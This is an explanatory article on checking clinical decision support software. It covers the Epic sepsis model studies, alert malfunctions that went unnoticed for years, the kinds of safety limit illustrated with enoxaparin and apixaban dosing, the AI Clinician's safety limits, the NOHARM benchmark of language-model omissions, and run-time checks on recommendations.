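# Independent, continuous checking of clinical decision support

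## Clinical decision support and how it goes wrong unnoticed

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician, or increasingly a patient, a recommendation, an alert or a risk score about a particular patient's care. In hospitals, most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the system in which staff write notes, order drugs and read test results. For example, it warns a doctor who orders penicillin for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy, or reminds a nurse who opens a chart that a vaccination is due. The organisation that makes a CDS tool is its developer, and the hospital or clinic that uses it is its deployer. Hospital analysts write many alerts themselves, which makes the hospital both developer and deployer. US law exempts some CDS from regulation as a medical device.

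Well-designed CDS improves care, and hospitals keep adding to it. A large hospital may run hundreds of alerts. Most testing happens before a tool goes live or shortly after. Staff then tend to assume the tool still works, and at several well-run hospitals that assumption was wrong for years.

### From fixed rules to agents

The oldest kind of CDS is the fixed rule, in which a person writes a condition and a response. For example, a rule might suggest a thyroid test if the patient has taken a certain drug for a year and has not had a recent test. Anyone with access to the rule can read it, and the same chart always produces the same result.

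A risk score replaces the written condition with a statistical model, which turns many entries in the chart (pulse, laboratory results, diagnoses) into one number. The hospital picks a threshold, and an alert fires when the number crosses it. Sepsis alerts usually work this way. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and the alert is meant to get it treated sooner. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality with each hour's delay in treatment.

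Image triage software applies a model to scans and moves suspected emergencies, such as a brain bleed, to the top of the radiologist's queue. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue.

Language models take a question in ordinary words, often with notes from the chart, and write a recommendation with reasons. They have no rule to read and usually no score to set a threshold on, and they can give different answers to two phrasings of the same question. A model becomes an agent when it is connected to other software so that it can place an order, book a test or message a patient. With every other kind of CDS, a person reads the output before anything happens, but an agent can act without that step.

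A dosing assistant for a blood thinner could be almost any of these kinds. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, prevent clots. Too little puts the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause a fatal bleed. For apixaban, a common anticoagulant, the US label recommends 5 mg twice a day for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that promotes clots. The dose is halved for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, a sign of weak kidneys. A programmer can write this as a fixed rule. A language model can also answer the dosing question, and it can answer harder questions that the three conditions don't cover, such as those about recent surgery or other drugs.

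Simple versions are already in use. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial from August 2022 to April 2023 in which alerts on apixaban and a similar drug, rivaroxaban, appeared in 243 encounters. The alert concerned an apixaban dose that was too low in 57.6% of them. Clinicians changed the prescription in 34.2%.

### The terms, with numbers

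In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 70 develop sepsis. The hospital's alert fires for 210 patients, 42 of whom have sepsis.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A study, usually done once, of whether a tool performs well enough for its purpose | Analysts run the alert on the records of 1,000 past inpatients and count its hits and misses |
| Sensitivity | The share of true problems that a tool detects | 42 of 70, or 60% |
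| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of alarms that turn out to be right | 42 of 210, or 20% |
| Calibration | How closely the stated risks match what happens | Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 develop sepsis |
| Verification | Checking actual outputs against safety limits, which are written conditions fixed in advance | The limit for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg of apixaban twice a day; a recommendation of 10 mg fails |
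| Monitoring | Repeated measurement of performance across many patients after installation | PPV is 20% in March, 19% in April and 13% in May |
| Drift | A change in the data, the patients, medical practice or the software that alters how well a tool performs | A new cancer ward opens and sensitivity falls from 60% to 45% |

PPV is the measure most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the same alert, with its software unchanged, is used in a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis. If its sensitivity and its false alarm rate among patients without sepsis stay the same, it fires for 12 of the 20 and for about 177 of the other 980. PPV drops from 20% to about 6%.

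Researchers often summarize a risk score's performance with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis score, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only how well a score ranks patients, a score with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms, and its risk estimates can still be far off.

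### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression with the same fixed weights at every hospital. Every 15 minutes it produced a score from 0 to 100, which was supposed to be the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, about 7%,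 and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the alert covered 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught the other 843, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12%, meaning that about one in eight alerts was for a real case, while nearly 7% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also gives a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis. This is only slightly higher than the 93% of all hospitalisations that were free of sepsis.

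More tellingly, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, 7% of all sepsis cases. Clinicians were already treating most of the others it caught. The hospital displayed alerts on only two units during the study, so clinicians never saw many of the 6,971 alarms, and the burden on them was smaller than that figure suggests.

Epic's own AUROC figures for the model were between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone, though he did not call its analysis wrong. The disagreement was about ground truth, the best available account of which patients actually had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability may have come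 from doctors who already suspected an infection.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wide range of external results for this first version, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past records. Hospitals that upgraded no longer use the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each switched to it. They set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity.

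| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at the threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The old version, run silently alongside the new one, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site, a real improvement, and kept most of its performance when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. However, a score of 20 still triggers an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The last row is also closer to a nurse's experience than the PPV row above it, because the PPV counts each patient once, while the last row counts every score over the threshold, and the tool produces a new score every 15 minutes. Silencing repeat alerts for eight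 hours reduces their number but does not make any of them more accurate.

Some caution applies to the 60%. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to roughly 42%. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases were not counted. And because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

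By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still on the first.

### Rules that fall silent

Anyone can read fixed rules, which might make them safer than a score. The best evidence on this comes from Adam Wright, a medical informatics specialist, and several groups of co-authors.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert should fire when a patient has taken the drug for a year and has not had a recent thyroid test. In February 2013 Wright tried to demonstrate it to outsiders, and it did not fire. The record system's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009,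 and nobody had updated the alert's rule.

The fault lasted more than three years because its effect appeared late and gradually. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have fired for them in the first year anyway. The fault therefore had no visible effect for twelve months, and after that reminders declined only slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. The researchers fitted a trend to the periods when the rule worked and estimated that 9,774 reminders had gone missing.

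This prompted them to plot the daily firings of all 201 active alerts. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, a test that Massachusetts law requires, had slowed in 2009, stopped, and come back in 2011. The log in which staff were supposed to record every edit had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic audit log was defective. They found the cause only by restoring backup tapes. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, and left the values blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed the conditions, also without a note. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts.

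By contrast, users reported false alarms quickly. When a software upgrade at the same hospital set off reminders at random, including a mammogram reminder for a two-month-old boy, many users complained at once. When a drug classification service failed and doctors got advice to prescribe aspirin-type drugs to patients already taking them, reports came in almost immediately, but finding the cause took weeks.

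Malfunctions also go unnoticed in commercial software, not only in systems a hospital builds itself. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked at 226 alerts over five years at Oregon Health and Science University, which used Epic's commercial system. They found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had noticed, and eight had innocent explanations. They could not resolve the other nine, partly because each edit to a rule overwrote the previous version.

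One of them involved enoxaparin, an injectable blood thinner. The hospital wanted every order for it to go through a form naming the clinician who would manage the treatment. Analysts had put a dummy entry for the drug on the order list, and choosing it triggered an alert that led to the form. In mid-2015, routine maintenance replaced the dummy entry with the real drug, which doctors could order without triggering the alert. The alert had fired 60 to 100 times a month. It now fired fewer than ten times a month, and only for doctors who had saved the dummy entry as a favourite.

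Kassakian and his co-authors estimate that any site with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year. That is probably an underestimate, because nine cases were unresolved and some faults don't change how often alerts fire. The survey in the Boston paper also suggests that malfunctions are common. Of 29 chief medical information officers, 27 had seen at least one, and none was totally confident of catching them all before they reached users. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and self-selected.

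*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) contains the largest collection, with 68 cases from 14 US sites. Users had reported 37 of them. In 33 cases the alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it did not fire when it should have. These counts don't show that missing alerts are the rarer fault, because most of the cases came from people describing problems they already knew about, and people notice an alert on a screen more readily than the absence of one. The collection also overlaps with the earlier papers (the lead reminder appears again), so the studies are less independent than their number suggests.

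Of the 68 alerts, 37 had never worked properly. One rule was meant to cover every form of heparin, another family of blood thinners, but its designer listed only the codes for the standard form, so it never fired for patients on low-molecular-weight heparin. Monitoring for changes in an alert's behavior would not expose a fault like this, because the fault was there from the start.

None of this work measures harm. Missing reminders can't be counted as missed tests, because good doctors order thyroid tests unprompted and one patient can account for many reminders. It is still unknown how many children went untested for lead or how many patients had an undetected thyroid problem.

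### What changes, and what the clinician sees

Clinical decision support software can get worse even when nobody changes it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the statistical reason. A model learns from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of chart entries X and the outcome Y. This distribution is the product of P(X), how often each kind of chart occurs, and P(Y | X), how often a chart of that kind goes with the outcome. If either changes, what the model learned no longer fits.

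In the amiodarone case, the patients hadn't changed, only the way the record described them. Inputs often change. For example, a new brand of drug arrives under its own code, or a laboratory sends the words "specimen hemolyzed" where a rule needs a number. In one of the 68 collected cases, a weight field switched from pounds to kilograms. The same fault could make the dosing assistant recommend the wrong dose. An 82-year-old man who weighs 80 kg and has healthy kidneys meets one of the three conditions and should get 5 mg. If the assistant reads the 80 as pounds, it calculates his weight as 36 kg, counts a second condition and recommends 2.5 mg. The doctor would see an ordinary dose for an elderly patient, and if the fault had suppressed a reminder instead, she would see nothing.

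New routes of administration cause similar confusion. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that recommended treatment for smokers who were not on any drug to help them quit. The alert's list of these drugs included varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, it was added to the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered this because he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

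A change in a hospital's patients is easier to notice when it is extreme than when it is gradual. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Epic's sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Clinicians would have seen more alarms, though each one looked just like those of the month before. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. If a hospital gradually took on more such patients, the model could get worse there while its alerts looked the same every day. Low expectations make this worse, because someone who already ignores an alert is unlikely to notice its decline. A clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient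 Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

Clinical practice also changes as guidelines and treatments are updated. If doctors begin ordering antibiotics earlier, the meaning of a score that includes antibiotic orders changes, even though every field in the chart is correct. In Oregon, an alert reminded staff in a blood-cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The hospital retired the clinic's department code, an administrative step that may have changed nothing in the clinic itself. The alert never fired again after March 2014, which staff would have experienced as one fewer interruption. A dosing assistant that no longer matches a current guideline is more misleading, because it keeps producing recommendations that were right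 when its developer wrote them.

When the software changes, the clinician may see a flood of alerts, as with the mammogram for the baby boy, or again see none. One hospital used an outside service to judge whether each imaging order was appropriate. A connection fault blocked the service's answers for four days, during which an alert that normally fired over 1,000 times a day never fired. An automated count of alerts detected the problem, and Wright and colleagues note that no complaints came in.

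A vendor's replacement of the language model underneath a tool is an especially awkward software change. None of the malfunction studies above includes a language model, so this argument relies on analogy. The nearest documented case is the switch between Epic's two sepsis models. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, nothing in the workflow changed except which model triggered the alert. The hospitals knew about the switch, adjusted the new model to their own patients beforehand and kept the old one running for comparison. A hospital whose dosing assistant depends on a language model hosted by another company may have none of these advantages, and may not even learn when the model was replaced.

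Suppose the old model asked for the patient's weight when the chart had no recent one, and its successor assumes a typical adult weight instead. The doctor would see the same screen, product name and tone, and a fluent recommendation with reasons attached. The graph that exposed the broken lead reminder would not reveal this change, because it showed that a rule had stopped firing, and the assistant still answers every question.

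## What "safe parameters" can mean

To find out whether a dosing assistant has begun to guess patients' weights, someone has to check its recommendations against safety limits. "Within safe parameters" can refer to any of four kinds of limit, which need different data and catch different errors.

An absolute limit applies to one output regardless of the patient, so a program can check it from the recommendation alone. A conditional limit depends on facts in the chart, such as a lower maximum dose for patients with poor kidney function. An input limit restricts the tool to patients who resemble those the developer tested it on. An aggregate limit applies to many outputs together, so no single recommendation can breach it.

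| Kind of limit | Assistant that doses enoxaparin, a blood thinner | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A single dose is at most 150 mg | The score is between 0 and 100 |
| Conditional | If kidney function is below 30 mL/min, the daily total is at most 1 mg per kg of body weight | If the patient is already on treatment for sepsis, no alert fires |
| Input | The patient weighs 144 kg or less | The patient is an adult with a recent blood count |
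| Aggregate | Each month, at least 99% of recommendations for patients below 30 mL/min are for one dose a day | Each month, PPV is at least 15%; of patients with a stated risk of 10%, between 7% and 13% develop sepsis; sensitivity differs by at most 5 percentage points between age groups |

The kidney condition follows the drug's US label. Most of the other numbers are illustrations of what a hospital might choose.

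A usable limit also has to cover missing data. Blank conditions stopped the lead reminder in Boston from appearing, and a blank in the chart can disable a safety limit in the same way. If nobody has measured a patient's kidney function, the condition "kidney function is below 30" is not met, so a program that checks only that condition allows the full dose. A safer rule allows the full dose only if the chart contains a recent value of 30 or more.

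Input limits depend on developers publishing which patients they tested their tools on. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* advises clinicians to choose tools that have been externally validated in places with similar patients and that have published reasons for their thresholds. The evidence behind a drug can have gaps too. According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, trials of enoxaparin's drug family have included too few very light and very heavy patients.

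Limits on overall performance need a separate condition for patient groups because an average can hide a gap between them. In the hypothetical hospital with 70 sepsis cases, the alert caught 42, a sensitivity of 60%. Suppose 50 of the 70 patients were over 65 and the alert caught 34 of them (68%). It then caught only 8 of the 20 younger patients (40%). With groups this small, some of the gap could be due to chance, which statistical tests can assess.

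### Four patients and one drug label

Enoxaparin's US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), recommends 1 mg/kg every 12 hours to treat a clot in a deep vein. It recommends the same dose only once a day if the patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute, is below 30 mL/min. The kidneys remove enoxaparin, so the drug builds up in patients whose kidneys are weak.

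A checker also needs the reason the patient is getting the drug. The label recommends 40 mg once a day to prevent clots in someone immobilised by illness. That is a quarter of the usual daily dose for an 80 kg patient who already has a clot.

The enoxaparin label gives no general maximum dose. It caps only the first two doses after one type of heart attack, at 100 mg for most patients. *Finding individualised treatment in obese needing enoxaparin (FIT ONE)* also notes the lack of a maximum. A hospital that wants an absolute limit therefore has to set its own. It might choose 150 mg, the largest prefilled syringe sold, because a higher dose is unusual enough to deserve a second look. For the input limit on weight, it could use about 144 kg. *Clinical Scenarios for Discordant Anti-Xa* reports that weight-based doses have a predictable effect up to about that weight, with very little data beyond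 it.

All four patients below have a clot in a deep vein. The kidney function of three of them is normal.

| Patient | Recommendation | Absolute: at most 150 mg | Conditional: fits the weight and kidney function in the chart | Input: 144 kg or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 80 mg every 12 hours | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80 kg, clearance 25 | 80 mg every 12 hours | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 80 kg, entered in pounds as 176 | 176 mg every 12 hours | Fail | Pass | Fail |
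| 60 kg, entered in pounds as 132 | 132 mg every 12 hours | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The patient with weak kidneys would get 160 mg a day instead of 80. No absolute limit could prevent this, because 80 mg is an ordinary dose. The 176 mg dose matches the incorrect weight in the chart, so it passes the conditional limit, and only the limits with a fixed ceiling catch it.

Nothing catches the error in the 60 kg patient, who would get more than twice the right dose. Because 150 pounds is 68 kg, the 150 mg ceiling misses this mistake in anyone who weighs 68 kg or less. The mistake can also keep the kidney limit from applying, because the usual formula for creatinine clearance multiplies by body weight, so a true clearance of 25 would come out as 55.

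Another input limit would help, such as requiring the weight to be within 20% of the last one on record. If the whole weight field had switched units, as happened in one of the malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected, an aggregate limit on the average dose would expose the problem within days, but it would not catch an isolated typing error.

### The AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, wrote limits for a real model, the AI Clinician, and tested it against them. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis patients in intensive care. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which sequences of decisions lead to a reward, in this case survival at 90 days. According to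 *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the training data came from 17,083 patients in Boston intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, so an input limit would have to check how closely a patient treated elsewhere today resembles them.

The researchers started from the two ways each treatment could do harm, giving too little or giving too much. Working with expert clinicians and the literature, they turned these into four conditional limits. The pressures below are in mmHg. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

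| Hazard | A decision is unsafe if | Clinicians' own rate when the patient was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean blood pressure is below 55, with no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean blood pressure is above 95, with more than 0.65 µg/kg of vasopressor a minute | 2.5% |
| Dehydration left untreated | Mean blood pressure is 55 or less and central venous pressure 5 or less, with no fluid | 54% |
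| Too much fluid | Mean blood pressure is at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and accumulated fluid over 10 litres, with more than 240 mL an hour | 37% |

The data contained 984,269 decision points. Clinicians made at least one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of them, and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The model did better than clinicians on three hazards, but the difference was not statistically significant on the fourth and rarest, untreated dehydration. The researchers then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, and the count fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure.

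The retrained model still breached a limit at 1.9% of decision points, because a penalty in training discourages such decisions without ruling them out. The researchers counted these breaches in their training data, so the figure is weak evidence about new patients. They did not measure whether patients fared better after "safe" decisions, and they call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

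The clinicians' rates raise doubts about the limits. If doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, either they were often negligent or the condition doesn't separate safe decisions from unsafe ones. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less sick, which suggests that doctors sometimes judged the low pressure tolerable. The data probably also still included some dying patients whose treatment doctors had deliberately stopped. Because there is no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The model's advantage held, but that doesn't show that any of the thresholds is right for a particular patient.

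### Right answers outside a limit, wrong answers inside it

Doctors sometimes breach a limit on purpose. Festor and colleagues give the example of patients with bleeding around the brain and narrowed blood vessels, who may get vasopressors to push their blood pressure abnormally high. A check based only on the pressure and the dose would flag this as unsafe.

For a 170 kg patient with healthy kidneys, the enoxaparin label recommends 170 mg every 12 hours. That dose exceeds the 150 mg ceiling, and the patient's weight exceeds the 144 kg input limit. A lower dose may also be acceptable. In *FIT ONE*, neither standard weight-based doses nor moderately reduced ones appeared to increase bleeding or treatment failure in obese patients. Exceeding the limits is therefore a reason to review this patient's dose, but it doesn't prove an error.

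A wrong recommendation that falls within every limit is harder to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to look. For an elderly patient with an estimated clearance of 34, the full dose twice a day is within the limits. But *A Clinical Practice‐Based Comparison of Conventional and Individualized Dosing Strategies* warns that routine blood tests can overestimate kidney function in some older people. If the patient's true clearance is 27, that dose is twice the recommended daily amount.

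Even if clearance were measured perfectly, the limit would separate patients at 29 and 31, whose kidneys work almost equally well. Enoxaparin's effect also becomes less predictable well before clearance falls to 30. The label recommends no dose reduction between 30 and 50, only watching for signs of bleeding. Moving the limit to 40 would flag more patients at risk of bleeding, but it would also flag full doses that other patients need to treat their clots.

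Other facts never reach the chart. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes a patient who loses fluid in ways staff can't record electronically. The software may recommend more fluid while the doctor at the bedside can see the patient already has too much. A limit that relies on the same record lacks the same information.

### Harm from what is missing

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch with limits. Two of the AI Clinician's hazards are omissions, but the model always outputs a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose, so a program can detect untreated low blood pressure by looking for zeros. A language model's written answer has no required fields. If it recommends the right dose of enoxaparin but leaves out the blood counts that the label calls for, it still passes every dose limit.

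A hospital can require every enoxaparin recommendation to mention blood counts. Rules like this work for items someone has listed beforehand. For an open question about a puzzling patient, nobody could list everything the response must include without first answering the question.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists write such lists for *First, do NOHARM*. Their benchmark uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not change the advice.

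To build the lists, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case, then merged and reviewed the results. This left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that scored 7 or more counts as an error, and so does recommending one that scored 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

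The main analysis in the latest version, from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the correct advice was the same.

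Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model, yet it would pass a test that looks only for forbidden content.

The rates do not measure how many patients come to harm. A language model graded the answers against the lists, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add unprompted. However, the rule that severe ratings be unanimous lowers the rates, as does any necessary action that none of the eight models suggested. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it had the specialists' lists, and an AI judge without such a list is much more likely to overlook omissions.

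*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a separate study by Draelos and colleagues, which found that 5% to 13% of four models' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. The two studies' questions and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but both found unsafe advice often enough to matter.

Doctors can fill some of the gaps. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans when they had access to a language model, but they often left out good advice the model gave them. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced a better result than either the physicians or the model achieved, so the physicians had also thought of things the model omitted.

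### Who chooses the numbers

Someone has to set the 150 mg ceiling, and experts disagree about it or make no recommendation. *Consensus on the Management of the Clinical Challenges of Venous Thromboembolism* finds no agreement on how to adjust doses above 100 kg. Dosing by actual weight risks giving too much of the drug, while capping the dose risks giving too little. *Anticoagulation approach in morbid obesity* compares the main guidelines. In 2018 the American Society of Hematology suggested using actual weight without a cap, on very weak evidence, but its 2020 guideline doesn't address obese patients. The American College of Chest Physicians makes no recommendation. A European working group found too little evidence that a cap makes treatment safer or more effective.

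The official standard for sepsis treatment is disputed. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg and given at least 30 mL of fluid per kg. *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that no single pressure target suits every patient. SEP-1 is the US national quality measure for sepsis care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes limited evidence for some of the steps it requires, and trials that have not settled whether patients do better with more or less fluid early on. A limit copied from the standard treatment would flag a tool for recommending less fluid, even when less may be right for the patient.

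One option is for regulators and professional bodies to set the limits. Everyone can then see the same limits, and developers can't choose ones their products already meet. But official limits change slowly and don't exist for many of the patients who most need them.

By contrast, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) rejects universal cutoffs and proposes that clinical and development teams set thresholds together for each application, according to its risks. This is persuasive for aggregate limits. A PPV of 15% may be acceptable if an alert takes a nurse one minute and unacceptable if it leads to drug treatment, and the same alert's PPV differs between hospitals. But nearly all of the researchers work for Google, which develops such models, and their proposal gives the developer a say in the thresholds its own models must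 meet.

A third possibility is for expert panels to set the limits. In NOHARM, the three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions they considered clearly right or clearly wrong. That figure leaves out the uncertain actions, where a limit would be most contentious. The AI Clinician's limits also came from experts, and practising clinicians breached two of them more than half the time.

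Who should set a limit probably depends on the kind of limit. When a drug's label gives a number, as enoxaparin's does for patients with poor kidney function, developers and hospitals have little reason to choose their own. Developers have to supply the input limits, because they know which patients they tested the system on. Hospitals know how common a disease is among their patients, so they should help set aggregate limits, and someone other than the developer should approve them. When experts disagree, a limit can still trigger a review of a recommendation, with a record of who chose the limit and why.

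### What a pass is worth

If the chart is accurate, a recommendation that meets every limit contains none of the errors that someone foresaw and wrote a limit for. How much this lowers the risk depends on how many harmful recommendations the limits catch. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations would cause serious harm. If the limits stop 12 of them, the risk among those that pass falls from 2% to about 0.8%. If they stop only 4, the risk is still 1.6%, and a doctor can't tell from a passed recommendation which risk applies. Language models also make errors of omission. Limits that caught every harmful action in the NOHARM answers, and nothing else, would miss more than 80% of the severe errors because those were omissions.

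## Checking each recommendation before anyone acts on it

Safety limits protect patients only if something checks each of a tool's recommendations against those limits before a clinician or an agent acts on it. A run-time check is software that does this automatically.

For the 80 kg patient with a clot and a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min, the dosing assistant recommends 80 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours, although the label's dose for kidneys that weak is 80 mg once a day. The recommendation goes to the check before it reaches the ordering screen. The check needs the drug, dose, interval and reason for treatment as separate fields, which a fixed rule already produces. If the assistant is a language model that writes sentences, either the developer has to make it fill in a form as well, or another program has to extract the fields from the text, and that program can also make mistakes.

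The check then looks up the patient's weight and kidney function. It should get them directly from the chart, because the values the assistant used may have caused the error. It calculates that the recommendation adds up to 160 mg a day, compares this with the limit of 80 mg, and logs the recommendation, the chart values and the limit it exceeded. The hospital has to decide in advance which of four responses follows.

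| Response | What the doctor sees | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 80 mg every 12 hours, perhaps with a warning | The patient gets a double dose if the doctor misses the warning |
| Block | No recommendation, and a notice explaining why | A patient with a clot has no dose until someone works one out |
| Replace with a safe default | 80 mg once a day | If the kidney value in the chart is wrong, the replacement is the error |
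| Send to a person | The dose a pharmacist has approved or corrected | It takes the pharmacist's time, and the patient waits |

### Why a small program can guard a large one

Checking a recommendation often takes much less knowledge than producing it. To decide how to treat a clot, the assistant may have to consider recent surgery, a dozen other drugs and several pages of notes. A program that checks the recommended dose needs the patient's weight, kidney function and reason for treatment.

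A program that small can also be tested almost completely. The label's dose reduction for apixaban depends on three conditions (age, weight and creatinine). In any chart, each is met, not met or unknown, which makes 27 combinations. An analyst can write down the right response to each one, add a few values on either side of each cutoff, and run them all in an afternoon. A language model can't be tested as completely, because nobody can list every chart and phrasing it might receive.

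The check also stays the same when the assistant changes. If a vendor replaces the assistant's language model and the new one recommends full doses for patients with poor kidney function, the existing dose limit still blocks those recommendations, even if nobody told the hospital about the replacement.

Omissions that nobody wrote a limit for and wrong weights in the chart can still get past the check.

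### When stopping is also dangerous

Many machines, such as lifts, can stop safely when they detect a fault. Clinical decision support often cannot, because the patient's illness continues while the software waits.

Blocking the recommendation for the patient with weak kidneys leaves a clot untreated. However, both schedules on the label begin with the same 80 mg injection and differ only in whether the next one comes after 12 hours or 24. The check could therefore release the first dose and hold the second, which gives a pharmacist 12 hours to look at the case. The safe default depends on which limit failed as well as on the drug. If the recommendation had failed the check because the recorded weight was more than double the last one, the first injection might itself be an overdose.

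The default should nearly always be to show a sepsis alert, because suppressing one may delay a patient's treatment by hours, while an unnecessary alert may take a minute of a nurse's time. Checking only the alerts also can't help patients whose sepsis the tool missed. To protect them, the check would have to test every score, including the low ones.

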